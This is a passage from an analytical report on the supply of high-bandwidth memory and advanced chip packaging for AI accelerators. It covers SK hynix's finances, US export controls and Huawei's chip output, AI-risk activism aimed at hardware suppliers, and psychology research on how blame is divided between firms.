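The ratio also affects which product a memory maker prefers, because HBM has to sell for about three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM to bring in the same revenue from a wafer. In October, SK hynix's finance chief said the company had agreed on 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers, and that the new terms would significantly narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM (박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). HBM was presumably less profitable, since the new terms reflect a higher value for HBM4.

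A converted line still has to produce stacks that customers accept. Nvidia tests each maker's memory with its own processors before buying in volume, and a failure can delay a maker by months. SK hynix had the most experience with HBM, but according to the market researcher TrendForce, problems with HBM4's data signals delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter of 2026. In the meantime, the company moved some of the idle capacity to ordinary DRAM. Samsung had more trouble with the previous generation, HBM3E. It unveiled a twelve-layer stack in February 2024 but reportedly did not pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025.

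Samsung is the world's largest DRAM maker, with 38% of global revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it needed a year and a half to qualify one product, a company new to DRAM would need far longer. The only other sizable DRAM maker is China's CXMT, with 9% of the market.

### SK hynix's results and the fear of a slowdown

SK hynix reported record revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion) and a record operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion), or 80% of revenue, for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was more than four times that of a year earlier and operating profit more than seven times, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

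If Bernstein's estimate of $7.6 billion is right, HBM brought in only about a tenth of the company's revenue. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to DDR5 server memory. Much of this memory also goes into AI data centres, but it has many other uses.

SK hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. It has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, including the biggest cloud companies, for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually run for five years, with prices that follow the market within a range agreed with each customer. Customers pay deposits to show that they will buy. The company says its DRAM and HBM are in effect sold out through 2029, counting sales still under negotiation, and that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply (권 and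 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*).

Investors are less confident. SK hynix's shares rose 10.9% on the day of the results but were still just over 50% below their mid-year peak (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Investors feared that AI spending would slow, because data centres were taking too long to build and might not earn enough. The day before the results, South Korea's central bank estimated that the country's exports could fall up to $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large American technology companies cut back.

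The fall in the share price is weaker evidence against a shortage than it looks, because a memory maker with an 80% margin could lose half its profit and still sell everything it makes if prices fell from extreme to merely high. The claim to be sold out through 2029 is also open to doubt. Nearly half of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 may still lack a long-term contract, and buyers in a shortage have reason to ask for more than they need. The customers who signed are largely the same cloud companies whose spending investors doubt.

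SK hynix is also hedging, by bringing forward construction of its new factory buildings but opening the cleanrooms inside them in phases and installing machines only as demand requires. The company could afford to expand faster. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026 and to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders, though part of that return comes from a one-off investment gain.

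A shortage into 2028 seems likely, since few large factories can open before then and demand would have to fall a long way to match supply. The forecast for 2029 and 2030 depends mostly on how much the cloud companies spend, and SK hynix has an interest in persuading customers to sign contracts early.

### Who else can do the packaging?

TSMC's CoWoS capacity has grown much faster than memory capacity, but customers have still looked for alternatives. Several other companies can place logic dies and HBM side by side in one package, but none is publicly known to have done so at anything like TSMC's scale.

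ASE, a Taiwanese company that owns another large packaging firm, SPIL, has the longest record of packaging chips with HBM. In 2015 it packaged the first one to be mass-produced, AMD's Fiji graphics processor, which had four HBM stacks on a silicon interposer. Since then, its work on AI accelerators has mostly been testing and the last part of TSMC's process, in which the finished module is mounted on its substrate. That work frees space and staff at TSMC, but someone still has to make the interposer and place the dies on it. ASE and SPIL also offer complete processes of their own. In February 2026, ASE forecast that its revenue from leading-edge packaging and testing would double that year to $3.2 billion, but this figure doesn't show how many accelerators it packages from start to finish.

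Amkor, an American firm with large factories in Asia, also takes on some of the later steps for TSMC's customers. In 2024 it agreed with TSMC to offer CoWoS packaging in Arizona, where TSMC makes logic dies that would otherwise have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor broke ground on a $7 billion site there in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. The plant will add capacity and reduce dependence on Taiwan, but it will do little to reduce dependence on TSMC, because it will run TSMC's process under an agreement with the company.

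Intel has the most independent technology. Its EMIB process embeds small silicon bridges in the package substrate, under the edges of neighbouring dies, so it doesn't need a large interposer. Intel has used it in products since 2017. Its most ambitious package, for a processor called Ponte Vecchio, joined 47 pieces of silicon, including eight HBM stacks. The American supercomputer Aurora contains 63,744 of these processors. This shows that the process works with HBM, but at the end of 2025 TSMC's lines could have packaged that many accelerators in a day or two.

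Wei welcomed Intel's packaging, which suggests that some of TSMC's customers had serious plans to use it. But switching takes time. The connections on a die have to suit the package beneath it, so a company normally has to choose between CoWoS and EMIB while it is still designing the chip. EMIB can therefore replace CoWoS more easily in future products than in current ones.

Samsung is the only company that makes HBM and advanced logic dies and also packages them together. Its packaging process, I-Cube, resembles CoWoS. Its best-known early customer was the Chinese internet company Baidu, whose first Kunlun AI chip combined a Samsung logic die with two HBM stacks. Baidu said in 2021 that it had put more than 20,000 of the chips to use. Later customers have included small chip designers such as South Korea's Rebellions. But designers mostly want Samsung's packaging together with its logic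 dies, and the largest designers get their logic dies from TSMC.

### Chips with less HBM, or none

Designers can also stretch the supply of HBM by putting less of it in each accelerator. Nvidia had planned to give Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, up to 1,000 GB of memory per processor. By August 2026 it was testing samples with 192 GB and 256 GB, both less than the 288 GB in the ordinary Rubin (권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said all of the company's customers were looking at how to optimise their memory, and some cloud companies were considering less HBM for the chips they design themselves (권 (2026), in *HBM 공급난에 엔비디아·AMD 사양 조정…삼성·SK 몸값 더 오르나*).

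One method is to use stacks of eight layers instead of twelve. The 96 DRAM dies that go into one Rubin would be enough for one and a half Rubins. Shorter stacks are also easier to make. If each layer had a 95% success rate, 66% of eight-layer stacks would work, compared with 54% of twelve-layer ones. Samsung and SK hynix aim to begin volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*.

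Each chip loses a third of its memory, so it can serve fewer users at once. With the 100 GB model and 1 GB for each user's conversation, a Rubin with 192 GB can serve 92 users instead of 188. If the shorter stacks are as fast as the taller ones, the chip can read its smaller memory in 10 milliseconds instead of 15, so its output falls from about 12,500 tokens a second to 9,200. But the DRAM dies from one chip with taller stacks would supply one and a half of these chips, which would produce 13,800 tokens a second, a gain of 10%. The gain could approach 50% if operators split the model across many chips, since they would not have to store a full copy on each.

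Either way, the extra output requires 50% more logic dies and 50% more packaging. Both are scarce, so Nvidia's interest in shorter stacks suggests that it expects HBM to be even scarcer. SK hynix told investors that customers want shorter stacks so they can build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory, and that it does not expect the change to hurt its business.

Other designs avoid HBM by keeping the model in SRAM on the logic die. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM. Three of these could hold the 100 GB model, with room left for only 32 users' conversations. The same three wafers could instead supply logic dies for very roughly 90 of Nvidia's B300s. Groq's first chip had only 0.23 GB of SRAM, which is why Groq needed so many of them.

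In return, SRAM-based chips generate text extremely fast, and some buyers will pay for that. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. Nvidia, which now sells Groq's technology, was in talks with Samsung about making its next Groq chip, the LP40, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026). A chip made by Samsung could bypass TSMC as well. But these systems mainly run models that have already been trained, and the leading labs still train their frontier models on accelerators with HBM.

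A third group of designs uses cheaper kinds of DRAM. Qualcomm's AI200 card has 768 GB of the memory used in phones. In 2025, Nvidia announced a version of Rubin for processing long prompts, with 128 GB of the memory used in gaming graphics cards. Such chips don't need CoWoS to connect their memory, but they produce text more slowly because their bandwidth is much lower.

Designers who switched to cheaper DRAM would still depend on Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which together take 88% of all DRAM revenue. The cheaper kinds are also in short supply. Revenue from the type of memory used in phones grew almost 400% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, mostly because prices rose.

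### Replacing a product and replacing a firm

Three companies make HBM, which has no close substitute for training frontier models. If all three stopped selling it, designers would have to use chips that are much slower or need far more silicon. If only one stopped, the effect would depend on which one it was and how long the others had to respond. Based on revenue in the second quarter of 2026, the remaining two would have to double their output to replace SK hynix, raise it by half to replace Samsung, or raise it by about a fifth to replace Micron. They could not do so immediately because memory is so scarce. Over two or three years they probably could, by converting ordinary DRAM lines, and makers of phones and PCs would bear much of the cost.

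CoWoS is in nearly the opposite position, since it comes mainly from one firm, TSMC, but has substitutes that already work on a small scale. If TSMC closed its packaging lines, production of most leading accelerators would stop within weeks, and no rival could take over that volume within a year. After that, TSMC's position in packaging would weaken with each new generation of chips, because designers could plan for EMIB or I-Cube from the start and packaging machines take only months to arrive. But TSMC also makes the logic dies for nearly all of these accelerators and the base dies in SK hynix's HBM4, so a designer that moved all its packaging to Intel would still depend on TSMC.

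## What happened when China was cut off from high-bandwidth memory?

Since the end of 2024, US export controls have barred Chinese companies from buying HBM from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron. China's chip designers had relied on imported HBM, so their output since then is the closest thing to a test of how losing it affects accelerator production. The best-documented case is Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series. Huawei probably made almost twice as many Ascends in 2026 as in 2025, but about half of them have no HBM, and most of the rest use foreign HBM that it stockpiled or that smugglers brought in.

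### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, issued the rule as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters of HBM had until 31 December to comply.

Under the rule, memory counts as HBM if its bandwidth density, the bandwidth of a stack or package divided by its area, is above 2 GB a second per square millimetre. SK hynix's HBM4, with a base of about 13 by 11 millimetres, reaches roughly 14. A package of that size would exceed the limit at 286 GB a second, while a whole DDR5 server module supplies only 51. The agency used density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let designers avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks. According to the official text, every stack then in production was over the limit,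 although *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, describes the controls as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E.

Companies need a US licence to send HBM to China, or to a Chinese-owned company anywhere else. The US licensing agency presumes it will refuse if the recipient is Chinese and approve if the recipient is, for example, an American company's plant in China. Companies from the US and allied countries may send some slower HBM to packaging plants in China without a licence if they account for the stacks and the finished chips fall below the limits for AI.

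The controls reach Samsung and SK hynix through the foreign direct product rule, under which the US claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, software or tools. Few chipmakers can avoid the rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that every chip in the world was made using at least one machine that triggers it.

The HBM controls apply to memory stacks only until a manufacturer packages them with a processor. After that, separate limits on finished chips apply. The agency said its aim was to "slow" China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips.

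### The rush before the deadline

Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues also give 7 million for the weeks between the announcement and the deadline, though both figures may come from the same estimate. They put Samsung's total direct shipments to China at 11.4 million stacks, and China's total stock, including stacks from other suppliers, at 13 million.

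Samsung had spare HBM stacks because it was struggling to get its memory into Western accelerators. Chinese buyers had months of warning, because the press and US officials had been discussing the restrictions. Sales before the deadline did not break the new rule, but Huawei was already under earlier US restrictions. Patel and colleagues say Samsung's other Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. A TechInsights teardown found older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910C. Both firms say they stopped selling to Huawei after the US tightened its rules in 2020 (Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*).

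Each 910C has eight 16 GB stacks, so seven million stacks would be enough for 875,000 processors if every package worked. That is more than all the Ascends Huawei made in 2025.

Some HBM has also entered China illegally since the deadline, partly inside other chips. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that public exposure had closed one large channel, but *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that smuggling was still going on in November 2026. Nobody knows how much HBM has been smuggled. Epoch AI estimated the quantity from unusual jumps in the revenue of two chip distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

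### Was Huawei short of memory or of logic dies?

Losing HBM could cut Huawei's output only if the company had logic dies to spare. Patel and colleagues estimated the supply of both. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US controls, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making more. They forecast SMIC's output from its factory capacity, the share of that capacity it might give to Ascend, and a cautious estimate of yield.

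One article forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, although it would have enough logic dies for 1,175,000. On those figures, the lack of HBM would reduce Huawei's potential output by about 31%. The article also says that SMIC alone could supply nearly 1.5 million chips that year, which would raise the loss to 46%. For 2026, it forecast a far greater loss, with about 300,000 chips instead of more than 5 million.

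The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the amount of memory Huawei seems to have had left. Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stockpiled stacks, or 10.4 million. If one package in five failed, its production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Huawei may have been rationing memory it could not replace, but packaging or poor logic yields could also have held it back in 2025.

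For 2026, Epoch estimated Huawei's output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Not HBM; probably close to the DRAM used in phones |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

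The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei reportedly expected to ship. The match is limited confirmation, because Epoch took half of the total, the 950PR figure, from a report of Huawei's plans.

Huawei's chip count nearly doubled from 800,000 in 2025, but the memory in its 950PR supplies 1.6 TB a second, half as much as the older 910C's. With the 100 GB model from the earlier example, the 950PR could generate at most 16 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 80 for Nvidia's B300. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for reading prompts, which needs less bandwidth than generating tokens. Measured by arithmetic speed, all of Huawei's 2026 chips together equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia's output that year equals 23 million.

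Epoch assumes in its model that HBM is the binding constraint on Huawei, so the model can't be evidence for that claim. Huawei's behaviour is better evidence. Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, which makes little sense unless it has processors waiting for memory. According to Patel and colleagues, China asked the US to relax its HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks, but did not ask for access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

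Rising prices are weaker evidence of the same effect. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000) for a 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier (China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026)). But HBM was getting more expensive everywhere, so the controls may not explain the whole increase.

HBM probably limited Huawei's output in 2026, but the forecast that Huawei could have made 5 million chips with unlimited memory is doubtful. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies that year, enough for at most 800,000 chips at two dies per chip. Huawei might have planned for more if it had expected more HBM, but nobody has shown that SMIC could have delivered the dies for 5 million chips, about six times as many as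 Huawei planned.

### How far Chinese HBM has come

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has moved quickly from one generation of HBM to the next but has not yet mass-produced any. In late 2025, ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* placed the company at HBM2, more than two generations behind the Korean and American firms. DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had by then sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, with mass production due in 2026. In 2026, Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relayed a Korean report that HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production that year.

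In October 2026, CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, the generation used in the B300, within two months. Only 20–30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK hynix (Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that production has begun in small quantities. Two Chinese chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, are testing the memory, and CXMT plans to expand in 2027, though none of the three companies has confirmed this (The Investor).

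At a yield of 25%, CXMT gets just over a third as much working HBM from a wafer as it would at SK hynix's 70%. The difference in skill may be smaller. If both figures describe finished eight-layer stacks, each layer succeeds about 84% of the time at CXMT and 96% at SK hynix, so modest improvements at each step could raise output a great deal.

Forecasts of Chinese supply depend heavily on assumptions about yield and timing. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimated that China could make enough HBM in 2026 for 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, but it assumed a yield of 70%. At a yield of 25%, the same production would equip only about 215,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs is sensitive to timing. CXMT was expected to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch assumed that most of this increase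 would come late in the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate by three-quarters.

Even 240,000 may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume on 25 November 2026. And in September, TechInsights expected most of CXMT's new capacity to go to ordinary DRAM for the time being.

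Huawei sells the 950DT with memory under its own brand, HiZQ 2.0, which supplies 4 TB a second, half the B300's bandwidth and slightly more than the H100's. Downing points out that Huawei has not said who makes the memory, so the brand name doesn't prove there is a new Chinese supplier. Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice as many data pins in a given area as the stacks Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce (TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026)). Huawei's problem so far has been manufacturing, and a denser design could be harder to make.

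### How much of this is due to losing HBM?

The US rule that restricted HBM also added controls on chipmaking equipment, and a companion rule added Chinese firms to a trade blacklist. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links CXMT's slow expansion to limits on importing critical equipment. A country that lost access to HBM but could still buy every machine would probably recover faster. But the equipment controls have gaps. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT avoided the blacklist in 2024, stockpiled years' worth of tools, and could still buy advanced machines from Japan for making through-silicon vias.

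Even without export controls, Huawei would have struggled to buy enough HBM in 2026, because it would have had to outbid Nvidia and the American cloud companies during a shortage. Because of that shortage, the stacks China could not buy went into other companies' accelerators. The controls probably changed who got AI chips much more than how many the world made.

China has not lost access to packaging in the same way. In January 2025 the US told chip factories to presume that any logic die made with a 16-nanometre or newer process is a restricted AI chip. A factory can overcome the presumption if, for example, an approved packaging firm confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. These rules make it harder for Huawei to obtain dies from TSMC through an intermediary again, but they do not stop Chinese companies from packaging dies made in China. Epoch AI considers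 packaging one of China's strengths, because firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience.

Fewer chips do not necessarily mean weaker AI models. Patel and colleagues argue that the Chinese lab DeepSeek would have released more advanced models in 2025 if HBM had been available. But DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish. Epoch attributes much of the difficulty of working with Ascends to immature software, which more memory would not have fixed.

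China's response also reflects its position as a country, which differs from a company's. A state investment fund put $2 billion into CXMT, and Chinese chip designers are willing to test memory from a supplier whose yields would be too low for buyers elsewhere. A company that one HBM maker turned away would have less reason to build a substitute, because it could still try the other two.

The controls have so far delayed Chinese accelerators without preventing them. Two years after the cut-off, CXMT is only beginning to make a generation of HBM that dates from 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of just under 1 million H100s in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That is only slightly more than it produced in 2026 with the help of stockpiles, smuggling and chips without HBM. Epoch expects Nvidia's output to roughly quadruple over the same two years.

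After 2028 the delay depends less on memory. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. In an optimistic scenario, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers in 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output, but less than Nvidia produced in 2026.

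## Have these suppliers been overlooked, and by whom?

Investors, governments and phone makers have noticed the firms that make HBM and package AI chips. People who think frontier AI development is dangerous have given them much less attention. Activists have protested repeatedly at AI labs, but the closest they are known to have come to protesting against the HBM makers is a small demonstration aimed at ASML, a Dutch company that sells machines to chipmakers.

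### Investors, buyers and workers

Epoch AI pointed out that by May 2026, TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix had become the three most valuable companies in Asia that were not state-owned. In July, SK hynix raised $26.5 billion by listing shares on Nasdaq. This was the largest US listing ever by a foreign company, and only SpaceX had raised more in a US share sale (Gordon 2026, *How SK Hynix just pulled off the second-largest U.S. share sale*).

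Renaissance Capital's *SK hynix prices US IPO at $149* (2026) reports that three investment firms had indicated interest in $7 billion of SK hynix's US offering. One was Situational Awareness Partners, the fund of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a widely read essay in 2024 predicting superintelligence. So at least one person who takes that prospect seriously had noticed SK hynix as an investment. The columnist Parmy Olson wrote in The Star's *AI breaking the memory chip business model* that other investors were selling Nvidia shares to buy shares in memory makers.

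SK hynix's owners openly acknowledge its importance. Chey Tae-won, who chairs its parent company, SK Group, wrote in a book published in January that AI systems might not work properly if another product replaced SK hynix's HBM. He added that "What used to be a peripheral component has become a core component." This is a selling point for investors, but it also acknowledges that AI systems depend on SK hynix's memory, which would be awkward for the company if those systems turned out to be unacceptably dangerous.

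Governments are also seeking this memory. In July, Chey described "near-chaotic lobbying" by countries that treat access to memory as a matter of economic security, according to Semafor's *AI memory shortage puts pressure on governments to act* (2026).

Consumers have mostly encountered these firms through higher prices. Gordon reports that Apple, Sony and Nintendo have had to raise device prices because of the memory shortage. In the class action *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics*, 17 individuals and small businesses accuse the three memory makers of conspiring to keep ordinary DRAM scarce. SK hynix added litigation risks to its listing documents before it finished filing them at the end of June, according to *SK hynix finishes filing for US depositary share offering* (Nam, 2026).

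Nilesh Jasani, a fund manager, argued in Asia Times that memory makers are easy to blame for these prices because "nobody boycotts a chip they have never seen". Device makers can blame them without offending anyone their own customers care about. Jasani thinks the lawsuit may deserve to fail, because the three firms that all moved towards HBM may simply have been responding to the same customers.

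The suppliers' own workers have also protested over pay. In April 2026, hundreds of union members rallied at Samsung's Pyeongtaek plant in a dispute over bonuses, DW reported. *You Know These AI Chips That Are Making Billions of Dollars?* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in October, about a dozen Micron workers held the first strike in Taiwan's chip industry.

Nearly everyone on this list wants the suppliers to make more memory, charge less for it or share the profits. The main exception is the US government, which has restricted sales to China but not to American labs.

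### Who has raised AI risk with them?

The clearest case of activists pressing a supplier over AI risk was a protest in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025. PauseAI (2025), a group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, organised the protest, and about 25 people joined. They targeted the Dutch government and ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

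PauseAI wanted ASML to supply only customers that commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept checks by an independent commission, and demand the same of their own customers. ASML's customers include TSMC and the three HBM makers. If ASML had agreed, those firms would have had to demand the same of Nvidia, and Nvidia of the labs. The protesters were therefore indirectly asking the HBM makers to take part, though PauseAI did not name them.

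PauseAI gave two main reasons for choosing ASML, and they apply unevenly to HBM and packaging. The first is that no other company can do what ASML does. This is nearly true of TSMC in packaging, at least for the next year or so, but each HBM maker has two rivals. The second is that ASML already refuses some customers on national security grounds, which shows that it can. The HBM makers have also had to turn away Chinese buyers since the end of 2024.

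TSMC appears in at least one proposal to stop AI development. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called for an end to the production of advanced AI chips and named TSMC and ASML as critical points, according to a summary in AllMind AI's *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can*. His proposal, at least as summarised, concerns where to intervene, not who is to blame, and a person can want governments to close a factory without thinking its owner has done anything wrong.

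No protest at SK hynix, Samsung or TSMC over AI risk seems to have attracted attention in English-language media. Groups in South Korea or Taiwan may have raised the issue locally, and shareholders may have raised it with the companies, without those media reporting it.

Actions against the labs are larger and easier to find. In March 2026, nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). In November, activists began a hunger strike outside Anthropic over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, reported that one striker threatened to continue for more than 40 days and to target OpenAI next. Nvidia has had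 at least one prominent critic, King Charles, who handed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a letter about the dangers of AI, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*.

Unfairness doesn't explain all of this difference. The San Francisco marchers wanted each leading lab to promise to pause if all the others did, and a memory maker cannot make that promise. SK hynix also doesn't decide whether Anthropic uses AI to build better AI. San Francisco has far more AI activists than Icheon, where SK hynix has its headquarters, so the size of a protest is a poor measure of whether a company deserves it.

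Academic work on the ethics of AI hardware is mostly about other harms. Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* that AI ethics researchers have neglected the chip supply chain. They held a two-day workshop in early 2025 with experts from universities, industry and policy. The paper covers toxic chemicals, forced labour in mining, water and energy use, and the exclusion of smaller economies.

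The paper by Arnez-Jordan and colleagues does not discuss catastrophic risk from frontier models. It proposes making AI hardware available to more people, which would trouble those who worry about that risk. PauseAI, for example, wants to keep the most advanced chips away from anyone building superintelligence. The paper supports the complaint that hardware firms get too little ethical scrutiny, but it gives no reason to think these firms share responsibility for what the labs build.

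### Harm done through another firm

Psychologists have studied how people divide blame between companies, though the experiments described here did not involve AI or chip suppliers. The most relevant ones suggest that people are too lenient towards a company that causes harm through another firm.

In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) told 150 people about a drug company with a barely profitable cancer drug. Some read that the company raised the price from $3 a pill to $9. Others read that it sold the drug to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. They rated how unethical the original company had been from 1 to 10, with an average of 6.9 for raising the price and 5.1 for selling the drug, although the sale left patients worse off. A third group saw both cases together and judged the sale worse. Stories about a contaminated building site and a coal plant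 produced the same reversal.

People might have been lenient because they assumed the original company did not know what the buyer would do, or could not control it. Paharia and colleagues tested this by stating outright what the company knew or could control, and by keeping the final price at $9 in every version.

| What the original company did | Average when people read one version (518 people) | Average when people compared all four (43 people) |
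|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a firm that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Made the same sale, knowing the price would rise | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid another firm to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who compared all four versions excused the company only when its knowledge was unclear. That seems reasonable, since a firm that could not foresee a harm deserves less blame for it. The averages for the other three versions are within 0.2 of each other, but the group was too small to rule out a modest difference between them.

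People who read only one version were harder to persuade. They still judged the company more leniently when it paid another firm to charge the higher price, even though the company knew as much and had as much control as if it had raised the price itself. That part of the leniency has no obvious moral basis.

If the same thing happens with AI, people who consider a memory maker on its own will tend to judge it too leniently. But the HBM makers may also deserve more leniency than the drug company. The drug company knew exactly what the buyer would do, and it could have kept the drug and left the price alone. A memory maker knows its HBM goes into AI chips, but it is uncertain whether those chips will contribute to a disaster, and the memory maker doesn't control how a lab trains or releases its models.

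Another experiment points to a cause of leniency that probably doesn't apply to HBM. Before some participants gave their rating, Paharia and colleagues asked them to consider whether the drug company had sold the drug to avoid bad publicity. This raised the average rating from 4.4 to 5.4, compared with 6.4 for a company that raised the price itself. Without the prompt, people had apparently not thought to question the company's motives. But HBM makers openly sell memory as their business, and nobody suspects them of using OpenAI to hide their role.

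### Blaming the name on the product

Consumers often hold a well-known company responsible for what its suppliers do. *A consumer perspective on managing the consequences of chain liability* (Hartmann, Forkmann and colleagues, 2022) starts from this tendency and studies how companies can recover when a supplier's environmental or social practices cause a scandal.

Blaming the brand can be fair because it controls its supply chain. A clothing company, for example, can usually inspect a factory or take its orders elsewhere. People can also blame the brand merely because it is convenient, since the brand is the only name on the label. For HBM, the argument from control is weaker than usual because chip designers cannot easily change suppliers during the shortage.

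This research fits the AI case only loosely, because the conduct that worries activists happens at the labs, not at their suppliers. Activists would naturally target the labs even if everyone had heard of SK hynix. But the research does suggest that if people came to object to the sale of HBM itself, they might still direct much of their anger at Nvidia or OpenAI.

None of this isolates the effect of fame. In the drug story, the original company was the larger firm, and it drew less blame by acting through a smaller one. The HBM makers, by contrast, sell to companies that are better known than they are. Obscurity may protect them further, but testing that would require an experiment that varied only the supplier's fame.

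### Why one necessary cause gets the blame

When an outcome needs two causes, people tend to pick out the one that is unusual or breaks a rule. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, introduce this well-established finding with the example of a forest fire, which needs both a match and oxygen but is blamed on the match.

In one of the earlier experiments they review, an administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none when the receptionist needs one. People tend to say the professor caused the problem if only assistants are allowed to take pens, but are much less inclined to say so if both are allowed. In another version, professors always took pens and assistants never did, and people still picked out the professor, so the rule matters more than the habit.

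One person's wrongdoing can also make another person seem less of a cause. In another experiment, an alarm goes off only if Suzy and Billy are in a room together. People think Suzy did less to set it off when Billy was not supposed to be there, although she did the same thing either way.

Icard and colleagues explain these results with a model of how people imagine alternatives. Sometimes people imagine that an act did not happen and ask whether the outcome would have been avoided. For a necessary cause, the answer is always yes. At other times they imagine that the act happened and ask whether the outcome would follow, which it does only if they also imagine the other necessary act happening. People more readily imagine others behaving as they should, so they often imagine that a wrongful act did not happen.

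If *p* is the chance that someone imagines the act happening, and *q* is the chance that they imagine the other act happening, the act's strength as a cause is (1 − *p*) + *p* × *q*. Suppose that people imagine an acceptable act happening 90% of the time and a wrongful one 30% of the time. The model then gives these scores for a lab and a memory maker whose contributions are both necessary for some harm:

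| How people regard the two acts | Lab | Memory maker |
|---|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Only the lab's is wrong | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Both wrong | 0.79 | 0.79 |

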